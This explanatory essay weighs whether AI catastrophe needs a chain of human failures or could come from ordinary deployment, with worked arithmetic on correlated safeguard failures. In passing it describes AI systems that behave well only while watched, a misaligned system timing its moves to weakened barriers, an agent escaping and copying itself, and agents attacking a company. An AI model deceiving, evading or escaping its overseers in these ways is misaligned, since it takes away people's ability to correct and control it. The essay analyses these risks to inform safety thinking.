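# Does AI catastrophe require a chain of human failures, or can it follow from ordinary deployment?

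## What exactly is in dispute, and what counts as a human failure?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much human error a catastrophe would need. On the stacked-failure view, a catastrophe could happen only if several people or organisations failed separately, one after another or together. For example, a laboratory might skip a test, a company ignore an alarm, and a regulator fail to intervene. On the ordinary-deployment view, lawful and competent use of AI could be enough. The disagreement is partly about machines and institutions but also, more than it first appears, about what the word "failure" means. An invented case illustrates this.

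Suppose that most of the firms that buy and ship the world's grain come to use purchasing software based on one AI model. In a year of poor harvests, the software at nearly all of them cancels orders within the same few hours. Ships stay in port, exporting countries close their borders, and over the following year about a billion people go hungry and several states collapse.

One account of the disaster is a list of blunders. The company that trained the model had seen it cancel orders like this during testing and released it anyway. The grain firms had removed the employees who used to approve large cancellations. A regulator had received a report of a smaller stoppage the year before and filed it without acting on it. On the day, staff at forty firms watched the orders vanish and did nothing for hours.

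In the other account of the same events, the fault had appeared in one test run in five thousand. That was well inside the limit in the company's safety policy and about the rate its competitors accepted. The model also wasted far less food than human buyers had. The grain firms dropped the approval step after two years in which the approvers had overturned eleven orders, eight of them wrongly. The earlier stoppage had cleared itself in an afternoon, and the regulator had thirty worse reports to deal with. Staff on the day saw their own firm cutting its orders ahead of a bad harvest, as a prudent firm does, and nobody could see that all the other firms were doing the same.

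The two accounts do not contradict each other. In *TASRA*, a classification of society-wide risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) cite a small real event that followed the same pattern. In the 2010 "flash crash", trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell file the crash under "diffusion of responsibility", their heading for harm where no one in particular is primarily responsible.

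### Terms and people

Catastrophe means harm on the scale of civilisation. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) roughly define it as harm that affects about 10% of the world's population (some 800 million people) but still allows eventual recovery. An existential catastrophe is irreversible, and the term covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and the permanent loss of human control over the future. The grain story would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one. A good argument that ordinary use could cause a famine therefore doesn't establish that it could cause human extinction.

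Ordinary deployment is lawful, intended use of AI by people and organisations that follow the normal practice of their time. This excludes use by terrorists and by firms that take shortcuts their competitors would not take, but includes use marked by haste or commercial pressure where those are normal.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, also describes agents as working with little or no human oversight. A person who gets bad advice from a chatbot may notice the mistake before acting on it, but an agent may place an order, make a payment or delete a file before anyone can review its decision.

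A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a toy example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to the spot rather than the coin, which worked equally well in training. Whether the same accident in a commercial product would be a human failure depends on whether a competent person would have thought of moving the coin.

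A barrier is any safeguard that has to fail before harm occurs, such as testing, monitoring, human approval or shutdown. Engineers layer barriers so that when one fails another still holds, and call this defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues define it as layers of *independent* safeguards. If forty grain firms each have a monitoring team, but every team relies on the same kind of screen, the teams may be closer to one barrier than to forty.

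Three sorts of people look after these barriers. The developer trains the system, the operator runs it in a product or an organisation, and the user gives it tasks. Bengio and colleagues use "developer" more broadly, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI, which includes many operators. The narrower meanings are more useful here because the three know different things. A developer can know how a model behaved in testing but not know that someone has since connected it to a power grid. The operator decides what the system may reach and what it may do without asking, and the user may know nothing about either decision.

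### What "requires" commits anyone to

The stacked-failure view holds that an AI catastrophe never happens without a chain of several separate human failures. A credible route to catastrophe that involves no human failure, or only one, is enough to refute it. Routes that do contain such a chain do not prove the view, however many there are, just as any number of house fires started by cigarettes would not show that only cigarettes can start them.

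The word "credible" matters somewhat in that argument, because the stacked-failure view can allow for a route with odds of one in a trillion. The fairest version of the view is probably that routes without F are too improbable to matter. Refuting that version takes an argument about odds, which is harder to find than a scenario. People on the ordinary-deployment side often offer scenarios, but a scenario shows at most that a route is coherent.

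Necessity also leaves open how worried to be. If C never happens without F, then

P(C) ≤ P(F),

that is, catastrophe can be no more probable than the chain of failures it depends on. Where such chains are rare the ceiling is low, and this is the reassuring reading. Where they are common the ceiling is high and tells you almost nothing. So two people can agree that catastrophe needs a run of blunders and still disagree completely about the danger.

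### Three standards of failure

A failure is an act or omission that falls short of some standard, so whether a case counts as a failure can depend on the standard.

On the *house-rules standard*, people fail when they break their own organisation's rules. A major advantage of this standard is that an investigator with access to the documents can check whether someone broke a rule. But if an organisation has no rule against an action, taking that action doesn't count as a failure. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how developers plan to manage risk as their models improve. Most such commitments are voluntary, so the company being judged has usually written the rules itself.

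Under the *common-practice standard*, people fail when they do worse than competent members of their field normally do. The definition of ordinary deployment uses this standard. Under it, a firm fails if it is much less careful than its peers, but not if the whole industry is equally careless. In a field as young as AI, normal practice has had little time to become good practice.

On the *coordination standard*, people fail when they fall short of a well-coordinated society, which would share what it knows, agree on limits and enforce them.

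Whether an event counts as a human failure can depend on which of the three standards is applied. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Nothing in this account shows that the engineers broke a company rule. Whether they fell below common practice depends on how rival companies were setting their brakes at the time. By the coordination standard there was clearly a failure, because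 a society with adequate regulation and liability law would not have left engineers to make that tradeoff under that pressure.

The trouble with the coordination standard is that it finds a human failure in nearly every scenario. The best-known story of catastrophe by reasonable steps is Critch and Russell's "Production Web." Companies adopt AI management software because it works. Firms that automate faster outcompete those that keep people in charge, products get cheaper, and the quality of life rises in almost every country. Automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, in a loop that needs nothing from outside. By the time people are sure that the loop no longer benefits them, they depend on it too heavily to switch it off, and it goes on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Every manager in the story acts as a competent manager would. Yet Critch and Russell note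 that regulation falls short, and they list people's inability to agree on when to slow down among the causes.

A defender of the stacked-failure view can cite that remark as evidence of a human failure, and on the coordination standard the defender is right. But a counterexample to the view would then have to be a disaster that people caused and that a well-coordinated society would still have let happen. Perhaps a danger that nobody could have foreseen would qualify. Almost every other man-made disaster counts as a human failure before anyone has looked at the facts. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the argument, which historians still contest, that interlocking railway timetables helped to bring about the First World War by forcing governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation. The trains ran as intended and many of the decisions were defensive, but the war is still a human failure on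 the coordination standard. "Catastrophe requires human failure" then means little more than "catastrophe requires that people do not prevent it". That is true by definition, and it isn't reassuring, because it puts no limit on how often such failures occur.

Even the number of failures is arbitrary. A failure to coordinate could count as one failure with eight billion participants, or as a chain with a link for every government and every year of delay, and nothing in the events determines which count is correct.

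In ordinary English, "accident" can either rule out blame or allow for it, and this ambiguity obscures the dispute. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads it as saying that negligent disasters are not accidents, which would limit the word to harm without blame. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, it is "structural" that suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

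The formal classifications do not settle what counts as a human failure either, because they sort risks by cause and intention. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from existing lists of AI risks, records whose action led to a risk, whether it was intentional, and when in the system's development it occurred. Critch and Russell ask whether the creators of a technology *expected* harm. Fault depends on whether the creators *ought* to have expected it, which neither scheme records. The disagreement is therefore substantive only under the two narrower standards, and mostly under the standard of common practice.

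### Four positions

With the standard fixed at common practice, the field divides into four positions.

The *unlikely-chain* position is that catastrophe needs several failures and that competent institutions seldom allow several to happen. Sceptics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker hold this position. He finds it odd to imagine engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to hand it control untested. Bengio and colleagues report a related argument from experts who think that monitoring would identify dangerous behaviour and stop it, which implies that these barriers would have to fail for a catastrophe to occur.

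The *likely-chain* position also holds that catastrophe requires a chain of human failures, but denies that this is reassuring. People do make one mistake after another, and they may respond badly even to obvious danger, so a moderately capable AI could be enough to cause a catastrophe (a low-competence scenario). In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger disaster as precedents for what they call organisational risk. They also stress that some accidents arise from complexity itself, so not all of these precedents clearly support this position.

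The *hard-problem* position is that careful people could still lose control of an AI system because nobody yet knows how to specify, instil and verify its aims reliably. Grey and Segerie describe misalignment as arising "despite good human intentions". But good intentions don't guarantee good practice, since a developer can mean well and still skip the test that everyone else runs. A case counts against the stacked-failure view only if the developer ran the test and lost control anyway.

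The *accumulation* position is that harm could add up even if nobody makes a mistake. In one version, called accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken a society until it cannot recover. The reasoning is that changing any one person's behaviour would often leave the danger unchanged. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the analogy of an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

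The ordinary-deployment view takes two forms, the hard-problem position and the accumulation position, and one person can hold both. Both are incompatible with the strict claim that catastrophe requires a chain of human failures. Someone who holds either can still believe that most of the risk comes from blunders, and anyone who believes that will want better-run laboratories whether or not catastrophe requires such a chain.

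### Where the risk categories fit

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and say that these categories overlap and don't cover every risk. The positions in this dispute fit the categories only roughly.

Misuse is deliberate harm, such as fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. It is by definition not ordinary deployment, so the ordinary-deployment view does not cover it. The two chain positions do cover it, because an attacker usually has to get past somebody's barriers, but they may not fit every case. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and its safeguards are easier to remove. If releasing such models is normal practice, one malicious person could be the only party who falls below the standard, and there would be no chain of failures.

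Malfunctions range from everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Both chain positions and the hard-problem position concern malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues say the severe cases require a system capable of undermining control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The hard-problem position is mainly about propensity, which developers cannot yet fully predict or control. Opportunity is largely up to operators, and proponents of the chain positions look for the blunder there.

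Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI across society and the economy. Bengio and colleagues discuss two kinds in detail: effects on the labour market and effects on people's capacity to think and decide for themselves. The accumulation position is mostly about these risks, but it also covers part of what people call loss of control. The three conditions describe active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, which can happen without any system malfunctioning.

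## Why do sceptics think catastrophe would take a chain of human mistakes?

Sceptics rarely set their argument out in steps, and probably no single writer would defend every step below. Put together from several of them, it runs like this:

1. Developers test AI systems before releasing them, and repair or hold back the ones that behave dangerously.
2. Unreliable systems lose customers, or bring lawsuits and regulators down on the companies behind them.
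3. People give AI systems power a little at a time, and can take it back.
4. When a system visibly misbehaves, people shut it down.
5. A catastrophe would therefore need several of these safeguards to fail together.

The first four steps are claims about how people behave, so evidence can count for or against them. The conclusion follows only if at least two of the safeguards apply to every possible catastrophe and each could stop it alone. An accident that is over in an hour would happen too fast for the market or the off switch to stop it, even if nobody had neglected either.

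### Pinker's version

Pinker stated the argument compactly in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He was answering the worry that a powerful AI system would pursue a goal literally, at the expense of everything else. People often tell this worry as a fable, in which a system told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make paper clips turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips.

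Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they assume both the brilliant but reckless engineers he describes and a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand what its instructions meant. He thinks intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals, so engineers could hardly forget to build in these abilities.

Only half of this argument concerns human failure. The other half, about the machine, would rule out the fable however careless people were, if it is sound. But it is hard to reconcile with Pinker's earlier argument in the same essay that clever machines need not want to dominate anyone, because being smart is different from wanting something. By the same reasoning, a machine could understand exactly what its owners meant and still pursue something else.

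Pinker finds it absurd that engineers with a strong safety culture would suddenly hand the physical world to untested machines. His evidence is the safety record of rich countries, where death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. But by his own account, governments and engineers learned from accident statistics, so the accidents came first. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's safety plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They point out that developers can't wait to observe a few harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole before deciding how to prevent them.

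Pinker also thought in 2019 that AI could handle only narrow problems that needed no step-by-step reasoning. That view was out of date by early 2025, when Shah and colleagues cited a single OpenAI system, o1, that ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems and among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad. The rest of his case doesn't depend on machines being weak, and he seems to have remained a sceptic. The writer Richard Hanania, who later published an email exchange with him about AI alignment, counts him among the smartest "anti-doomers" alive.

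### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor give a detailed account of how people take up a new technology, which Pinker's essay lacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their long essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, that doing so needs no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects on society will take decades to unfold. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

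Much of the essay is about the gap between invention and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Other people then have to turn the methods into products, individuals and firms have to decide to use the products, and society may have to change its laws and the way it organises work. These later steps can be much slower than invention. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

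Older technologies followed a similar course. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors and generators made little difference to productivity, because factories had to change their whole layout to benefit from electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

On this view, whether an AI system is safe depends mostly on where and how people deploy it. *At a glance*, the index to the pair's newsletter, lists a March 2024 essay titled "AI safety is not a model property". The 2025 essay illustrates the idea with fraud. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, nothing in the request shows whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. So the defences that matter are email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which act after the email is written.

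Narayanan and Kapoor would protect against misalignment in much the same way, using audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-outs and a rule that a system can access only what its task requires, all borrowed from other branches of engineering. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would start approving decisions without checking them, or the firm would lose out to a less careful rival.

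They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They use "speculative" for a risk that may turn out to be zero and that research could show to be zero, which doesn't mean the risk is improbable. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. The chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because further observation is unlikely to settle it.

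The essay supports the stacked-failure view less than its tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor set out to describe the median outcome, and they could be right about that while being badly wrong about rare disasters. They also argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This objection undercuts alarmed forecasters' estimates, but it also applies to the claim that blameless routes to catastrophe are too improbable to matter. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe their thesis as "a very weak claim", which makes it easier to accept but means it can't support much.

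### Testing before release

The case for relying on tests is strongest for what Shah and colleagues call mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a blackout. They leave severe harm from such mistakes out of their main safety work, for reasons close to Pinker's. They argue that ordinary safety engineering can drastically reduce the risk when there is no adversary, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They admit that this is partly because "severe harm" is such a high bar. They also recommend making the system more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking that its actions are safe before it takes them, and releasing it in stages.

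This is a real concession to the sceptics because it comes from people who take catastrophe seriously, but it is limited. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and on misalignment, which they define more narrowly than usual as harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. In both cases, an adversary may be trying to get around the tests. They set aside "structural" harms, which arise between many people, organisations and AI systems and which no change to a single person or system would have prevented. They exclude these harms because a developer has little power over them, and they don't claim that testing prevents them.

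Anyone who relies on tests also assumes that operators and users will treat a system much as the testers did. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of this assumption failing. In one, a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate when Epic validated it. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Past records contained that clue, but it did not yet exist for patients whom nobody had diagnosed.

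Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Nobody seems to have tested Google's Gemini image generator on historical figures before its release. Narayanan and Kapoor use these failures to explain why cautious sectors adopt AI slowly. This is a fair explanation, though the sepsis tool still reached hospitals.

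Better tests would have caught all three errors. But some behaviour can't appear in any test, because its causes don't exist until after release. Shah and colleagues say that deploying a model is one of the best ways to discover what it can do, since its users will probably find abilities that the company missed. Worse, they say, someone outside the company could find a technique that makes models already in use much more capable, suddenly giving users everywhere abilities that had never been tested for safety. Similarly, testing one firm's copy of the grain-buying software in the invented example can't show what happens when nearly every firm runs it. A sceptic can reply that companies can release systems in stages, which does help if the surprises appear while there are still few users.

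### Customers, courts and regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main way people stay in control of AI, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. Their case study is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has been cautious and fairly open, leads the field in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Four companies make a small sample, but Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause the commercial failures, which is hard to dispute in Cruise's case because it lost its licence.

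Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that people may avoid dangerous AI systems before anything has gone wrong. If they can't verify what a system is aiming at, using it is risky, and they may prefer to give the job to a person with simpler tools. She also doubts that buyers want machines that pursue a goal by any available means. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. A household robot could be very good at tidying up without looking for strange new ways to do it. Customers might therefore steer developers away from the most dangerous designs without thinking about catastrophe.

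For this to work, users have to notice failures, trace them to the product and be free to switch to another, and operators have to bear the consequences of the harm they cause. Grace doubts that operators will bear all of them. Some of the harm falls on other people, so she thinks the market will probably settle on systems that pursue goals more single-mindedly than is good for society. She also grants that people may find an AI system useful enough to use even if they don't trust it.

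Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the market alone is enough to ensure safety. They say races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, in industries such as meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation, and that they stop once regulation makes companies pay for the harm. They concede that this hasn't happened with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a given harm and regulators have been slow. They expect some uses of AI to be more like transport and others more like social media.

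Markets and courts also handle catastrophe worse than other kinds of harm. A product that fails disastrously once in ten years can still outsell its rivals in the other nine. After the failure, there may be nobody left to pay damages, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that a careless company's eventual collapse is little consolation if the company "might take down civilization with it". They imagine one AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and loses data on a catastrophic scale, though they consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.

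Some developers now express the same doubt about the market. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make the risks more acute. Anthropic had tried to get companies to compete on safety, but Amodei had come to think the risks required more caution than that.

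### The gradual handover

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. They imagine asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so a machine that took orders that literally would never get control of an economy.

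Grace argues that a clever person today can do far more than a clever person in the Stone Age, mostly because of what society provides, such as technology, wages, legal rights and a position in which others listen. People can withhold much of this from AI systems and keep what the systems earn. If AI at first does only a small part of the world's thinking, its attempts to gain power would be slow, and people might have decades to practise dealing with them. She also observes that the standard argument for existential risk from AI applies almost word for word to corporations, which have abilities that no individual has and pursue goals that are clearly not humanity's. People have more or less kept corporations under control.

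The gradual picture depends on operators extending a system's permissions only as it proves reliable, and keeping the staff and skills needed to take the work back. It also depends on users still being able to manage without the system. In the grain story, the firms waited for good results before they dropped the approval step, but they didn't keep the approvers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will constantly be tempted to let AI do ever larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the risks to deter them.

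Good conduct at low stakes also predicts good conduct at high stakes only if the system behaves the same way in both. A system that behaved well because it was being observed would pass every trial on the way to higher-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models, but they regard it as a manageable engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception. Even without deception, trust can be misplaced when a developer replaces the model inside a product that thousands of firms already use, because the firms trust the new model on the old one's record.

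Shah and colleagues partly agree with the sceptics about speed, since they expect AI to improve without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into it. But if AI takes over much of the research, that effort could grow very fast, leaving people little time to notice problems and react. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the claim that AI's impacts arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. This limited objection seems right, because AI could spread as slowly as electricity did and still, unlike electricity, help to improve itself.

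### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument for slow effects would hold however fast AI methods improved. They are more explicit about its limits in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), where they point out that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Safety from attackers depends on whether a new capability helps attack more than defence, and on how much society invests in resilience, meaning its ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Their 2025 essay had already called for resilience, and by May 2026 they were complaining that governments had been reluctant to pay for it.

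They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but thinks AI creates risks that even its developers don't foresee. Thompson writes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

Narayanan (2026) gave the clearest qualification two months later in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He said that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously, though he denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview the same year, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he called existential threats a valid thing to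 worry about but still expected AI's large effects to take decades. In August he and Kapoor published "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an essay on early evidence from two case studies, so they evidently think no such discontinuity has occurred yet.

This exception is a problem for the view that catastrophe requires a chain of human mistakes. If every leading developer automates its research, doing so is common practice, and a discontinuity could occur without any company falling below that standard.

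### Shutting a system down

Visible trouble often leads people to act. The flash crash of 2010 brought new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt the market automatically. A sceptic who expects the same with AI has to assume that operators or users will notice what is happening, recognise it as a problem, have the authority to stop it, and lose less by stopping than by carrying on.

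Each of these can fail. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI attacked the technology company Hugging Face over several days, and Common Dreams reported that nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Harm is harder to recognise when it is diffuse, as the long argument over social media feeds illustrates. Developers may also carry on even when they see a danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that even worried developers fear slowing down because competitors could get ahead.

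Better supervision may not be enough. Shah and colleagues warn that a system becomes harder to supervise the further its abilities exceed the supervisor's, especially when it works at machine speed and scale, and they plan to use AI to help. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider an AI agent that escapes from an obscure operator and copies itself, leaving no single system to switch off. They would rely on well-protected infrastructure and good cybersecurity to contain it, but they also say that governments have been slow to fund this kind of resilience.

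### Failed barriers and failed people

Even if the premises about barriers are right, they don't establish the stacked-failure view, which is about people, because a barrier can fail even when everyone responsible for it does a competent job. The errors that testing missed illustrate the difference. Somebody probably did fall below common practice with the Gemini image generator, since historical figures are an obvious thing to try. But a competent team might well have missed the sepsis tool's error, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that errors of that kind are hard to catch in complex models and that the methods for catching them aren't good enough yet. Sydney's developers guessed wrong about how people would use a new kind of product, and it isn't clear that their competitors would have guessed better.

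A sceptic who infers human failures from failed barriers has to assume that barriers fail only when somebody does worse than competent colleagues would have done. Pinker more or less assumes this, at least for catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim it, and neither does Grace. She ends her list of objections by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

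## How improbable is a chain of failures?

Much of the reassurance in the stacked-failure view comes from multiplying small probabilities. If each of several safeguards rarely fails, and a disaster requires all of them to fail at once, the disaster should be far rarer than any single failure. This reasoning holds if the safeguards are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of another more likely. If the safeguards around AI aren't independent, a disaster can be as much as 100,000 times more likely than the multiplication suggests.

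Suppose the purchasing software in the invented grain story now has four barriers around it: testing before release, monitoring, human approval of large cancellations, and shutdown. An exposure is any occasion when the software starts to make a harmful cancellation that only the barriers can stop. Each barrier fails in one exposure out of 100. All the numbers in this example are made up for illustration.

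### Four independent barriers

If there are k independent barriers and each fails with probability q, the chance that all of them fail in one exposure is qᵏ. Here q is 0.01 and k is 4, so the chance is

0.01⁴ = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million. A fifth barrier of the same quality would make it 1 in 10 billion. A sceptic can therefore admit that every safeguard is mediocre and still expect the whole set to hold.

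Exposures add up, however. The chance of getting through one exposure safely is 1 − qᵏ, and the chance of getting through N of them is (1 − qᵏ)ᴺ, provided the exposures are also independent of one another. The chance of at least one complete failure is therefore

1 − (1 − qᵏ)ᴺ.

For 100 exposures, the chance of at least one failure is about one in a million. A billion exposures would produce about ten failures on average, and the chance of at least one would be above 99.99%. So wide use can make a very rare event almost certain, even if no barrier gets worse and no employee becomes careless.

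Risk can accumulate over time as well as through wide use. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that even a low risk of destruction builds up over the next few thousand years, provided the risks are not perfectly correlated. If a thousand exposures would all end in failure for the same reason, or none would, then they are no more likely to produce a failure than one exposure.

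### When one cause defeats every barrier

Disaster is much more likely when the barriers against it tend to fail together, although correlation between exposures can make it less likely. A common-cause failure is one in which several barriers fail at once for the same reason.

Suppose the grain firms use a single AI model for almost everything, including writing the tests, monitoring orders, drafting the summaries that human approvers read, and advising managers on when to switch the software off. Suppose the model also treats mass cancellation as prudent in a bad harvest. It would have left that case out of the tests, and it would raise no alarm about the orders and recommend approval in its summaries. The managers would then see no reason to act.

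Let β be the share of each barrier's failures that come from a cause that defeats all four, and suppose that β is 0.1. Nine in ten of each barrier's failures still have nothing to do with the other barriers. But the chance that the shared cause strikes in a given exposure is

βq = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

The four barriers could also fail separately, but this adds less than 1 in 100 million, so the joint probability is about 1 in 1,000. That is 100,000 times what it would be if the barriers were independent. Over 100 high-stakes exposures, the chance of at least one complete failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

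If the barriers were independent, it would take ten million exposures to reach the same 9.5% probability. In this example, a modest amount of dependence raises the risk as much as a 100,000-fold increase in use.

Dependence also weakens the usual remedies. A fifth barrier adds almost no protection if the shared cause defeats it too. Making every barrier ten times as reliable cuts the risk by a factor of 10,000 if the barriers are independent, but only by a factor of 10 if β stays the same. Adding a barrier that fails one time in ten would reduce the risk just as much, provided it fails independently of the others. For the shared cause to add no more risk than four separate failures happening together, β would have to be about one in a million.

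A shared cause can make barriers fail together even if they have no component in common. Suppose the firms use four unrelated systems, but in 1% of exposures, perhaps those in the weeks after the developer replaces the purchasing model, each barrier fails half the time. All four then fail together in 1 of every 16 of those exposures. Across all exposures, that is about 1 in 1,600, even though the barriers are as good as before in the other 99%. Cappelen and colleagues worry about a similar problem, which they call equilibrium fluctuation. Safety methods may usually keep ahead of AI's abilities, but new abilities can appear before those methods cover them, and most of the danger could come from these short gaps in coverage.

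An opponent can also be a shared cause of failure. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) compares a misaligned AI system with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to contain, but a capable system with conflicting aims might also work against the people trying to contain it. Such a system could wait until all four barriers were weak. Each barrier's average failure rate would then be a poor guide to the chance that all four fail, because exposures would no longer occur at random.

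Common causes also make human failures harder to count. In the grain example, four barriers fail because of one decision, to use the same model for four jobs. That decision counts as a human failure only if competent firms normally use separate models. Even if the shared cause is an obvious blunder, such as a chief executive cutting every safety team's budget, it is one failure rather than a chain.

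### Fewer exposures, and lessons from near misses

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still object to the number of exposures. Most bad cancellations would delay only one ship. A famine requires a cancellation that spreads to nearly every firm in a year of poor harvests, and there may be only a few such occasions. If there were five, the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.5% with the common cause and 5 in 100 million without it.

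This is a strong reply to the argument from scale. It also fits the historical record, because a billion potentially catastrophic exposures at 1 in 1,000 would have produced about a million catastrophes. But that record comes mostly from weaker systems with less authority, so we can't use it to estimate how many dangerous occasions lie ahead. And a 0.5% chance is still high for a famine that affects a billion people.

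The sceptic can also object that q and β don't stay fixed, because people learn after near misses. Carlsmith expects that a serious failure could lead to recalls, new laws and stricter standards. He notes that high-profile nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

How much people can learn from near misses depends partly on whether the barriers fail independently. If they do, exactly three of the four fail about 400 times for every time all four fail, so people would see hundreds of near misses before the disaster. With the common cause, there are nearly 350 complete failures for every near miss. Near misses are therefore most common where the risk is lowest. Real common causes would probably give people some warning in some cases, because they would defeat only two or three barriers or occur first where little was at stake.

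### Do alignment techniques fail together?

So far β has been an invented number. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for signs of dependence among the AI safety techniques that developers use or might use. They knew of no earlier work devoted to the question. In their illustration, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if they were independent. If they were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single technique fails.

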